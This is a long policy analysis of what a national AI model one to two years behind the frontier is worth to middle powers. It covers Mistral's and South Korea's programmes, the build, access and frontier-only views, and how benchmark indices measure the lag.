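# What a national AI model one to two years behind the frontier is worth

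## What a trailing national model is and what it is meant to guard against

A national AI model is one that a country builds or controls at home, with public backing or for a public purpose, so that its government and firms need not rely on foreign models. Officials usually call such projects "sovereign AI", which Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, defines as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. American and Chinese companies make the frontier models, the most capable at a given date. Most other countries whose governments are now paying for a model are middle powers, which have money, universities and industry but still cannot match the United States and China in AI, so their models trail the frontier.

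The question is what a model one to two years behind the frontier is worth to such a country. The lag is the time since a frontier model first reached the trailing model's current level. A model two years behind in December 2026 can do roughly what the best models could do in December 2024.

### How developers make a model and run it

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The numbers start out random. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of a word throughout an enormous body of text, and repeatedly adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning skill. Post-training then makes it a usable assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning,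 in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training software adjusts the weights to make whatever led to success more likely.

One example is Large 4, from the Paris company Mistral. It has about a trillion parameters, and Mistral trained it in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) puts the number of chips at 3,800. By Mistral's own figures, three further weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%.

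Training can also be much cheaper. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes how Motif, a South Korean start-up with fewer than 30 employees, trained the best open model from outside China with access to 768 Nvidia chips. The paper puts the computing cost at about $15 million, including failed experiments. Salaries and data are extra, but most governments could afford the total.

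Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training needs thousands of chips working in sync in one place for weeks, and then it ends. Inference takes far less computing per answer and can be spread over many smaller sites, but it continues for as long as people use the model, so its cost grows with the number of users. Even one working copy of a trillion-parameter model needs a group of linked chips, because at one byte per parameter it fills a terabyte of memory, several times what one of today's AI chips holds. A country that can train a model but has few chips left over can serve it to only a few ministries.

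Nearly all of this computing power, or compute, depends on foreigners. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that American firms design most advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute and China has 15%. Chatham House concludes that full self-sufficiency is impossible even for those two countries.

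A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The owner or the owner's government can end the service at any time. In June 2026, the US government temporarily banned Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them on their own machines, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The licence may still set limits. Kan and colleagues cite the Chinese company Moonshot, which requires any business earning over $20 million a year from serving models to negotiate a separate agreement before serving Moonshot's Kimi K3.

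### Degrees of independence

A government can call very different models national. In the most independent case, a team trains a model from scratch, starting from random weights and doing the pre-training itself, and only the chips are foreign. The team then knows what data went in, owes nobody a licence fee, and could repeat the training.

A cheaper route is to download a foreign open-weight model and train it further on local text (fine-tuning). Saudi Arabia's state-owned company HUMAIN built its Arabic models this way from Llama 2, a model by the American company Meta, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce. This gives the country a copy that nobody can take back, but the copy contains whatever the original developer put into the weights, and the next upgrade depends on that developer releasing another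 open model.

The cheapest option is to run a foreign model, more or less unchanged, on domestic hardware. The Chinese company Zhipu AI sells this as "sovereign LLM infrastructure", a bundle of Chinese models and local hardware. CSET names Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya as countries that can host AI locally in this way while remaining dependent on Chinese technology. The data and the ability to switch the model off stay in the country, but the skill to build a successor remains abroad.

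CSET's term for the whole range is "partial sovereignty". Singh and Sengupta add that a country can seek independence when it trains a model, when it runs one, or at both stages, and that it can lose independence later: a home-made model may pick up foreign dependencies through updates and links to outside services. They also put the matter into a formula. A country's control over its models, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

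M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, capped at 1,

where x is spending on models, a is how well the country turns money into capability, D and C are its control over data and over compute (each also from 0 to 1), and θ is how strongly those two reinforce each other. The first part rises with spending and flattens out. The last part is a product, so a country with excellent data and no chips gets nothing from it. Singh and Sengupta chose these curves for convenience and did not fit them to evidence, but the product captures something that budget officials seem to have noticed. In South Korea's next programme, 3.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion won will go on 10,000 Nvidia chips and the rest on training data, as Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported.

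### Five programmes in late 2026

France relies on a private company, Mistral, which released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding, but Maier places it in the middle of the pack.

South Korea's state competition is down to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government will pick two finalists in February 2027 and start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme a month later.

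Japan has committed up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years to a consortium headed by SoftBank, with 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026 and the rest dependent on progress (Chen, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, 2026). The consortium's company, Noetra, began full-scale research in July with 44 investors, aimed mainly at robots (NEC, *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, 2026).

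India's government is spending about $1.14 billion on its IndiaAI Mission, which supports shared compute and models for Indian languages from firms such as Sarvam AI. In 2026, CSET found that the country still depended on American chips and cloud companies.

In the Gulf, Saudi Arabia has HUMAIN, and the United Arab Emirates has partnered with Microsoft and the local firm Core42 to run its government on AI by 2027, using a cloud under national control.

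### The South Korean dispute over foreign parts

South Korea has had to decide publicly what counts as a national model. In June 2025 its government announced a competition to build one, and that August it chose five of fifteen teams. It planned to judge them about every six months, dropping the weakest each time and giving its resources to the remaining teams. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert review for 35 and user testing for 25. For the first round, the government rented computing power equivalent to about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips and spent about $45 million on data.

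The Ministry of Science and ICT's guidance called for a model developed domestically from design through pre-training and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. The teams presented their models at the end of December 2025. Within days, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of a rival start-up, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open model from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. At a public session in Seoul on 2 January, Upstage's chief executive showed the training logs and saved intermediate versions of the model, KoreaTechDesk reported. Ko apologised. Others then pointed to similarities between SK Telecom's model and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. SK Telecom replied that the similarities were in the code for running the model and were unrelated to its training, according to Digital Today.

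Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, fared worse. The ministry disqualified it on 15 January for using encoders from Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Encoders are smaller networks that turn images or sound into numbers a language model can use. The ministry ruled that teams could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and retrain them on their own data, as reported in The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Naver replied that it had its own encoders and had made minimal use of Qwen's. The government disregarded this explanation because it came after the evaluation had begun, according to Asia Business Daily. Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply.

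Kan and colleagues partly side with Naver, because the encoders are separate from the main language model and the government settled its rule on foreign components only after the teams had submitted their work. As insurance against a cut-off, the rule was stricter than it needed to be, since Naver had the files and the licence was free, so Alibaba could not have taken the encoders back. The rule makes more sense if the worry is a hidden flaw in foreign weights, or a national team that never learns to make encoders itself. It did not cover the largest foreign component, the Nvidia chips on which the teams train. The state supplies these chips, about 768 per team in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

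Motif won the vacant place and built the Korean model that scored highest on the benchmarks, but it was eliminated in August 2026 because the judges marked it down for usability and likely effect on Korean industry. A government that runs such a contest wants several things besides raw capability.

### Five dangers

Governments give many reasons for these programmes, including jobs, prestige and the survival of local languages. The security reasons are to guard against five dangers.

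The most obvious risk is loss of supply, in which a foreign government or company withdraws a model, a cloud service or a line of chips, and whatever ran on it stops working. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues for a national model mainly for this reason, as an "always-on fallback" for times when access to American systems is severely limited.

Short of that, a foreign provider may keep the service going but raise prices, slow responses, supply a weaker version or ask for a political favour in return. The essay cites reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos model. Another official could refuse such access. A country with a tolerable model of its own has something to fall back on if negotiations fail.

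A national model is also meant to guard against cyberattacks. Anyone with a capable model can quickly find weaknesses in software, so a defender without a comparable model may learn of a flaw in a hospital's or power company's systems only after an intruder has exploited it.

Foreign influence over public information is slower and harder to see. People ask chatbots about politics, history and health, and when the chatbot is foreign, a developer abroad has chosen its training text and decided which subjects it avoids. Calling a model domestic does not remove this problem. Singh and Sengupta ask whether a model built inside a country would still compromise that country's sovereignty if the training data carried the values and ideology of others.

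The last danger is domination, in which one country gains AI so powerful that it can impose its will on the rest economically or militarily. The essay's example is nineteenth-century Japan, whose fleet could not challenge the American steam warships that arrived off its coast.

A trailing model may be a good answer to one of these risks and no answer to another, depending largely on whether the task involves an opponent. A tax office that loses its foreign AI service needs a replacement good enough to sort letters and draft replies, and a model that could do that last year still can. In a contest, how good the model needs to be depends on the rival's strength. The essay likewise distinguishes a country's need for some capable model from its need for a frontier one, and limits the second to fields where relative ability decides the outcome, such as national security and winner-take-most markets.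 South Korea's government seems to view cyber defence as one of those fields. Its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave cybersecurity threats as one reason for adding a frontier programme to the existing competition, Lee reported.

A model's degree of independence also matters, and it doesn't closely track how capable the model is. A Chinese open-weight model on a server in Nairobi will keep working after a cut-off, but it does little to limit foreign influence because a Chinese company chose what went into it. A weaker model trained from scratch on a country's own archives, but run in a rented American cloud, does more to limit foreign influence but is vulnerable to a cut-off.

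A lag of one to two years fits what these governments can now hope for, though measured lags vary with the model and the test. In 2025, South Korea set out to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. By October 2026, its vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, was calling it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies. He thought that with about 5 trillion won of public money and the same amount from private investors, the country could come close to China's best open models, and that a model of that standard would solve many problems (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). But the Chinese models keep improving while national projects are being built. Japan's Noetra, for example, expects to switch on its main data centre, with about 27,500 Nvidia chips, in June 2028.

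## Three views of what such a model is worth

Writers on national AI disagree about whether a model of the standard Ryu has in mind for South Korea would be worth the money. On the build view, a trailing model is worth having, mainly as insurance. On the access view, a country gets more from the same money by securing foreign frontier models and learning to use them well. On the frontier-only view, no model short of the frontier protects anyone, so a country should either compete seriously or stay out.

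Despite their disagreement, nearly everyone in the three camps thinks a middle power needs frontier AI for at least some purposes, and nearly all doubt that such a country could build it alone. The fullest statement of the frontier-only view comes from someone who also argues, elsewhere, for buying access.

### The case for building

The former British official who wrote *Against Comparative Advantage* once helped to turn a national model down. The Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the UK's AI safety institute, decided that "BritGPT", as people called the idea of a British model, was not worth the taxpayers' money. The essay is an exercise in making the strongest case for the other side, and it grew out of a worry that arguments like the Taskforce's resemble some famously bad advice that the World Bank once gave South Korea about steel. Its reasoning comes down to four steps:

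1. A country needs frontier AI wherever a small gap in ability leaves it open to attack or lets a rival pull steadily ahead.
2. It cannot rely on American companies for that AI.
3. It cannot rely on open-weight models either.
4. So it should build models of its own.

The argument that a country needs AI of any kind rests on a comparison with electricity. Many people can use one model at once, as long as there are chips to run it, and almost any trade can use it as an input. A country without AI would therefore fall behind in most things, and the former official points out that no high-income country lacks abundant electricity.

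On this view, access to American models is already becoming conditional. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak limit models with strong hacking abilities to approved users, and OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, in a similar way. The companies also want to stop distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has responded in part by cracking down on educational accounts and checking research organisations and start-ups more strictly. The US government has its own reasons to give some countries better access than others. It shares the F-35 fighter with allies in tiers, based on how closely they align with it and how much they invested, and it could treat models the same way. The former official stresses that access can shrink by degrees. Customers already get different speeds and text allowances, and every control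 that a company adds for safety gives the US government another way to reduce access without ending it.

A middle power might try to prevent this by threatening to withhold something the Americans need, such as the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. The former official thinks the threat works only for a country that can bear American retaliation, in the chip trade and beyond, and few middle powers could.

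Open-weight models look no safer as a long-term plan. Governments or companies may decide that models above a certain strength are too dangerous to release, and Meta cited its internal safety thresholds as part of its reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Frontier models also cost billions to develop, which is hard to earn back from a model that is given away. When the essay appeared, Alibaba had kept its two latest Qwen models closed. Even if Chinese companies keep releasing weights, using them is riskiest in the fields where a country most needs strong AI, because nobody can yet reliably find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. American companies may also keep releasing weights, but they will hold back any model good enough to compete with the ones they sell.

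The last step does not follow neatly from the premises. They call for frontier AI, but the former official proposes only that a middle power back a laboratory that tries to improve on the best open-weight models, while the government's priority remains getting access to American ones. In an emergency, then, the trailing model would stand in for the frontier in defence and other contests, where the former official considers a small gap dangerous. The case for the model has to be that it is better than having none, and that it is useful enough in other ways to justify its cost while access lasts.

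The essay suggests that a country with a better alternative to American models has more to bargain with, and that American companies then have less power over prices. Domestic firms and the security services could use their private data to build specialised systems on the national model, and American models might use some of those systems as tools. The laboratory could also do hard engineering that benefits everyone, as DeepSeek did in China by getting its models to work on Huawei's Ascend chips. Because governments find it hard to agree on how to share costs and benefits, the former official would start with separate national laboratories and link or merge them later. The backers would be companies that want to stay competitive without relying on American AI, which in Japan include Sony, Honda and SoftBank.

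The precedent is the Pohang Iron and Steel Company, or POSCO. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against making steel on grounds of comparative advantage, arguing that the country would do better to make other things, such as machinery, and import its steel. South Korea had almost no iron ore and little domestic demand for steel, and the largest nearby market was dominated by Japan's Nippon Steel, the most efficient producer in the world. Because of this advice, the US Export-Import Bank refused POSCO a loan. By 1981 the World Bank was describing POSCO as the world's most efficient steelmaker. Four years later its costs were below Nippon Steel's and two-thirds below US Steel's, and in 1986 it signed a joint venture to modernise a US Steel plant in California. The World Bank admitted in 1991 that it had not expected South Korea to succeed in changing its comparative advantage. The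 former official concludes that countries partly create their advantages by investing, so a government should place some bets on fields where its country is still weak.

The story shows that experts can misjudge what a country will become good at, but it is a limited guide to AI models. POSCO caught up with the leaders and then passed them, which goes beyond the essay's goal for a national model, so it is a better precedent for trying to reach the frontier than for building a fallback. Steel is also an easier industry for latecomers. A tonne of ordinary steel is worth much the same whichever mill made it, so a newcomer can win customers on price. Steelmaking methods change slowly, so a mill that takes several years to build still opens into much the same industry, while a model that takes two years to build faces competitors that did not exist when work began. Steelmakers can buy iron ore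 from many sellers, whereas American firms design most of the advanced AI chips. POSCO is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and a fair test would include the state steelworks that lost money.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argues on economic grounds that Europe should build its own models. In his essay "Build or surrender", posted on 15 October 2026, he called it "a fundamental mistake" to leave frontier models to the United States and China (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He says Europe made the same mistake with the internet and now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. Whoever owns a closed model decides what it costs, what customers may do with it and which versions stay available. Five days later, Mensch added that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building,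 and that applications running on American or Chinese models would damage its trade balance.

Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, made a similar case with an example from software engineering. Software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. Those salaries mostly stay in the country where the engineers live, but without European models the new spending goes to the United States.

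Mensch has a large stake in this argument. Mistral was valued at €21 billion in September, and it plans to raise more capital and to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. His argument also depends on customers choosing the European model, since the trade balance improves only if they do, and they have a reason not to if it trails the American ones. The insurance argument doesn't depend on this, because a fallback can be worth its cost even if it sits half idle for years.

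### The case for buying access and using it

A year earlier the European Commission might have sided with Mensch. In September 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called European-made AI "essential for our future independence", according to Tech Policy Press' *State of the Union 2025* (2025). The Commission was also backing AI "gigafactories", data centres with over 100,000 advanced chips, and had received 76 expressions of interest in setting them up.

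In her State of the Union address of 16 September 2026, von der Leyen told the European Parliament, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology", and said Europe could still draw the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes this as a major shift.

Von der Leyen argues that most of the value in AI comes from applying it, and that Europe has the industrial data to do so. A general model has been trained on a great deal of text about turbines, but the manufacturer has the records of how its own turbines fail. A European company that combines a bought model with those records could have a product that no American laboratory can match. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises initiatives in health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, as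 sectors where industrial AI is promising and Europe holds the data. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026) reported that she repeated the point about manufacturing data on her way into an informal EU summit in Dublin. On 30 November she and the EU's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a plan with ten measures up to 2030 and six priority sectors, according to Gaveas (2026), in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*.

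AI seems to be an exception to von der Leyen's general policy on imports. Earlier in the September speech, *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026), she complained of "too many dangerous dependencies". Europe gets more than 80% of many critical raw materials from China, and she announced a European corporation to buy and stockpile them. A government can't stockpile access to a model that runs on someone else's computers, as it can rare earths.

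The reversal also concerns models more than computing capacity. Margarida Silva, a researcher at the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, told Soares and Jahangir that a pending EU law on cloud services and AI aims to triple the EU's computing capacity. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface accepted that Europe need not win the race to build the largest models, but she thought it needed enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep any lead it gains in applications, because expertise at the frontier compounds. Her view is close to an argument for building models, if only to retain people with that expertise.

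Constantin groups the head of Legora, which sells AI tools to lawyers, with von der Leyen. Application companies also have a commercial interest in this question, and it is opposed to Mensch's.

Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) set out the theory behind this position most clearly in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister. They define sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices about AI in a world where every country depends on others. By that standard, a government with a mediocre model of its own and no access to better ones has lost sovereignty, because it can do less than before. In his foreword, Blair calls failure to use the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty.

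Song and colleagues think a state wants three things it cannot fully have at once: control over its systems, the most capable systems, and regulatory, industrial and foreign policies that fit together. They would prioritise access to frontier models, then wide adoption. They think a government can improve its position by pooling the country's demand so that suppliers compete for it, and by requiring systems to work with more than one supplier's models. They recommend small models for local needs. They also want some domestic computing capacity for health care and national security in case foreign supply fails, though they think advocates of AI sovereignty often overstate how much is needed. They warn that the localised clouds and hardware bundles foreign companies sell as "sovereignty as a service" can look like control while making a country more dependent.

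Chatham House sets out four routes for a middle power, each with drawbacks. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML, but it has to guess which part will matter in the 2030s and then keep its position there. Britain let Google buy the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, which Chatham House now counts as a major strategic loss. A country can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has with the United States, but it then relies on that superpower staying willing and able to supply it. It can pool resources with neighbours, which makes each of them harder to bully but will not match a superpower's scale. Or it can hedge, as Japan does by buying American chips and models while paying for Japanese-language models for government work. Hedging takes considerable expertise and may make every supplier suspicious.

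National models have a place in two of these routes, pooling and hedging, so Chatham House is close to the build view. It differs mostly in scope, advising a hedging country to be truly independent in defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive government services, and to accept dependence in everything else.

Anton Leicht, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, reaches the same policy in *Import Imperatives* from a gloomier starting point. He expects AI to make the margins between winners and losers very thin. High-frequency traders already spend heavily to save microseconds, and he thinks other industries may become like theirs. AI-produced regulatory filings, lawsuits and fake media could overwhelm governments that lack AI of similar quality to deal with them. Criminals and hostile states will be able to use near-frontier models too, by stealing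 them, tricking them into misbehaving or downloading them. A country therefore needs a model close to the best, and he thinks it cannot build one. The data centres opening in 2026 are far larger than the ones that gave the United States its present lead, and the most ambitious middle-power projects are meant to reach the capacity America had a year ago.

Leicht worries that a trailing national model fails slowly. A government that ignores AI will at some point get a shock and may change course. One that has put a couple of hundred million into a national project will hear that things are going well and wait another year, because admitting the mistake is embarrassing. Meanwhile, it may push ministries and companies to use the national product. He describes French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of meetings logging in to a home-grown substitute for Zoom that doesn't work, then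 talk by phone instead. He would give a national developer limited support, on the same terms as anyone else and never at the expense of imports.

His alternative is a set of agreements between governments and the large AI companies. He divides the risks of importing AI into three levels. First, a supplier may behave like a greedy software company and raise prices or send a weaker model. The remedy is to stay able to switch suppliers. Second, it may behave like OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and hold back computing power that it has better uses for. Nobody can stockpile AI, so the importer needs suppliers in several countries and some data centres at home. Third, it may cut a customer off entirely, as Russia did with gas. A country cannot rule this out at a bearable cost, but it can run security work in its own protected data centres and keep a developer that trails the frontier among its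 close allies. He suggests Mistral as a joint fallback for Europe.

The most detailed version of the access view also includes a trailing model, shared by several countries. The access agreements it relies on are hard to find. Leicht's closest example, the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, had stalled by the time he wrote.

### The case that only the frontier counts

In June 2026 the US government banned Fable 5 for domestic security reasons. It used export controls because they were the quickest tool available, and allies lost the model as a side effect. Writing just afterwards in *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) concluded that an American administration can cut off its allies without much thought, and that no economic interest reliably prevents this. He also assumed that frontier models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. If both claims are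 true, a country either owns a frontier model or is at the mercy of those who do, and anything less than competing for one is "sovereignty theatre".

He argues against what he calls fast-followers, developers that stay a fixed distance behind the frontier. If Washington restricts access to the best models and countries need those models to prosper, a country with a trailing model is about as exposed as it was without one. If Washington does not restrict access, the country can import better models than it could make, and should spend its money on using them. The trailing model adds little in either case, so his argument does not depend on how likely Washington is to restrict access.

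Leicht also expects following the frontier to get harder just when it would matter most. A developer can imitate a publicly available model by distilling it, or at least by seeing what it can do, but not a model that only the US government and a few favoured buyers can use. The leading laboratories also use their own AI agents to speed up their research, so a follower with weaker agents falls further behind every month.

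Competing seriously would take a coalition, which Leicht imagines as the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea welcome to join later. It would spend roughly $500 billion over four years and hire researchers from the American laboratories, partly for their knowledge of the labs' methods. If the US government tried to block its supply of chips, the coalition would threaten to withhold the machines and materials that American chip companies depend on. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet. If things went well, the project might have a frontier model about two years after its launch.

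He still counts himself among the critics of national frontier projects, and he offers the essay both as a plan and as a reductio ad absurdum, meant to show that nobody will pay the price. He accepts the logic but doubts the premises. The market may develop in a way that makes followers' models good enough. The United States may prove less erratic, so that bilateral deals hold. The current method, which depends on enormous computing power, may fail and give way to one that others can catch up with. Even so, he thinks the evidence has been moving towards the worst case. But he predicts that no coalition will pay, so he falls back on access deals, while noting that the countries making them will never quite control their own fate.

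The argument against followers is weakest in situations between its two cases. The former British official expects access to shrink gradually. A country may lose its best supplier for three months, lose it only for some uses, or keep it at twice the price, and a trailing model could be worth something in all of those situations. Leicht grants part of this. He writes that followers reduce American companies' leverage a little and provide secure service for work that doesn't need a frontier model, so governments should encourage them where ordinary economic policy can do it cheaply. But he denies that they are an answer to the emergency. Before the Fable shutdown, however, he had proposed Mistral as a fallback for a complete cut-off, which would also be an emergency. The two positions are consistent if a country needs the fallback to keep hospitals and tax offices working and the frontier model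 to avoid being dominated.

Much of the dispute turns on questions of fact.

| Question | Build view | Access view | Frontier-only view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the United States keep selling its best models to allies? | In part, on terms that tighten | Mostly, if buyers negotiate well | No |
| Will good open-weight models stay available and safe to use? | Not dependably | Perhaps, as one source among several | It hardly matters, since they trail too |
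| How much important work needs the best model? | Defence and other contests | Possibly most competitive work | The work that decides a country's fate |
| Can a follower keep its lag steady? | With difficulty, if state and industry pay | Perhaps, at rising cost | No, once the best models are out of sight |
| Does a trailing model win better terms from foreign suppliers? | Yes | Other assets and pooled demand count for more | A little, but not in a crisis |
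| Does a national model take money and attention away from using AI? | It need not, since firms can build on it | Yes, above all if the government protects it | Yes, if it stops short of the frontier |
| Will the leader's advantage become decisive? | In some fields | Uncertain, as the gains may spread | Yes |

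## How far behind national models are, and whether the gap is growing

The three camps disagree about whether a follower can keep its lag steady, partly because the lag is hard to measure. Published estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of four.

### How to compute a lag

Researchers usually measure the gap by scoring many models on one scale and finding when a frontier model first reached the trailing model's score. A single test makes a poor scale because the best models soon get nearly everything right, so the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index.

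The statistics resemble those behind school examinations, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) explains. Each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model of ability C should score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Software then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results. Epoch AI fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. The points mean little alone, but when the index began, a gain of five went with a doubling in the length of task a model could manage.

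Mistral Medium 3.5 came out on 28 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 142.5 points. OpenAI's o1 was the first frontier model to reach that level, with 142.7 points, on 17 December 2024, so Mistral's model was a little over 16 months behind at release. The best model available that April had 161.7 points, about 19 more than Mistral's. If the earlier relation between points and task length still held, the best model could complete tasks about fourteen times as long as Mistral's could.

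The estimate is accurate to within a few months at best. Epoch AI's 90% range for Medium 3.5 is 139.7 to 145.3 points. Progress also comes in jumps, so the first frontier model to reach a given score is usually somewhat better than the follower, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Reading the date from a straight line through the leading models' scores avoids this problem and gives a lag of 15 months for Medium 3.5.

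The table shows the results of the first method for some other releases, using Epoch AI's scores from September 2026. DeepSeek-R1 and the Kimi models are Chinese and open-weight.

| Model | Released | Score | First frontier model at that level | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 121.0 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 11.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 3.5 |
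| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 7.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |

These lags are measured on release day, when they are smallest. The lag then grows by a month every month until the developer releases a better model. Mistral Medium 3 was about 8 months behind at release. Epoch AI scored no better Mistral model until Medium 3.5, by which time the lag had grown to more than 19 months. Medium 3.5 cut it only to 16 months. According to Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* page, Medium 3 ranked 25th of 115 on release and later fell to 157th of 248. A country whose developer releases one model a year, each a year behind at release,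 will on average be using a model 18 months behind.

### China's open models

The gap is best measured for Chinese open-weight models, which South Korea's vice science minister has named as the standard to aim for. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it put the gap at four months and 8 points. Both estimates may be too low in months, because the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months.

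When Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, some people thought it had closed the gap. It ranked third on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, within three points of the top model, according to the company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* had already concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost disappeared. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calculated that Kimi K3 lagged by about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index, but by four to five months on Epoch AI's scale, or six months using trend lines. The article prefers Epoch AI's scale because Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand and gave 58% of the total to agent work and short coding problems.

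Tests that developers cannot see in advance tend to show a larger gap. On FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it rests on private questions or withheld answers, and the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The 12-point figure understates the gap because it counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released. The best models that anyone could download scored 32, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. 杨 (2026) pointed out in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that they also scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, which got 36.

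The gap probably looked smaller in earlier results partly because developers trained for the public tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so its index may also understate the gap. But Artificial Analysis also added harder practical tasks, and the trailing models may simply be worse at them. Either way, the newer results are the better guide for a government, because no developer has trained its models on a ministry's own files.

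The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a wide gap as well. In its tests on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%. Claude Opus 4.6, released eleven weeks earlier, scored 63%, and GPT-5.5, released a day before DeepSeek's model, scored 79%. The agency has an interest in American leadership, but independent estimates for particular skills also show a lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months in cyber work, as of October 2026, and at about seven months in following furniture-assembly photographs.

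The leading models have since improved. Kimi K3 has 157 points, and in September new models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached 166 and 164, according to Epoch AI's *Models* page. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code. The best open-weight model in Artificial Analysis's October results scored 28%.

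### The national models themselves

Mistral Large 4 is too new to be included in Epoch AI's September scores. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated news report, says that the preview version's score fell from 38 to 25 when Artificial Analysis introduced its private tests. The finished model scores 26, and Maier notes that this places it tenth of the 23 models in that comparison.

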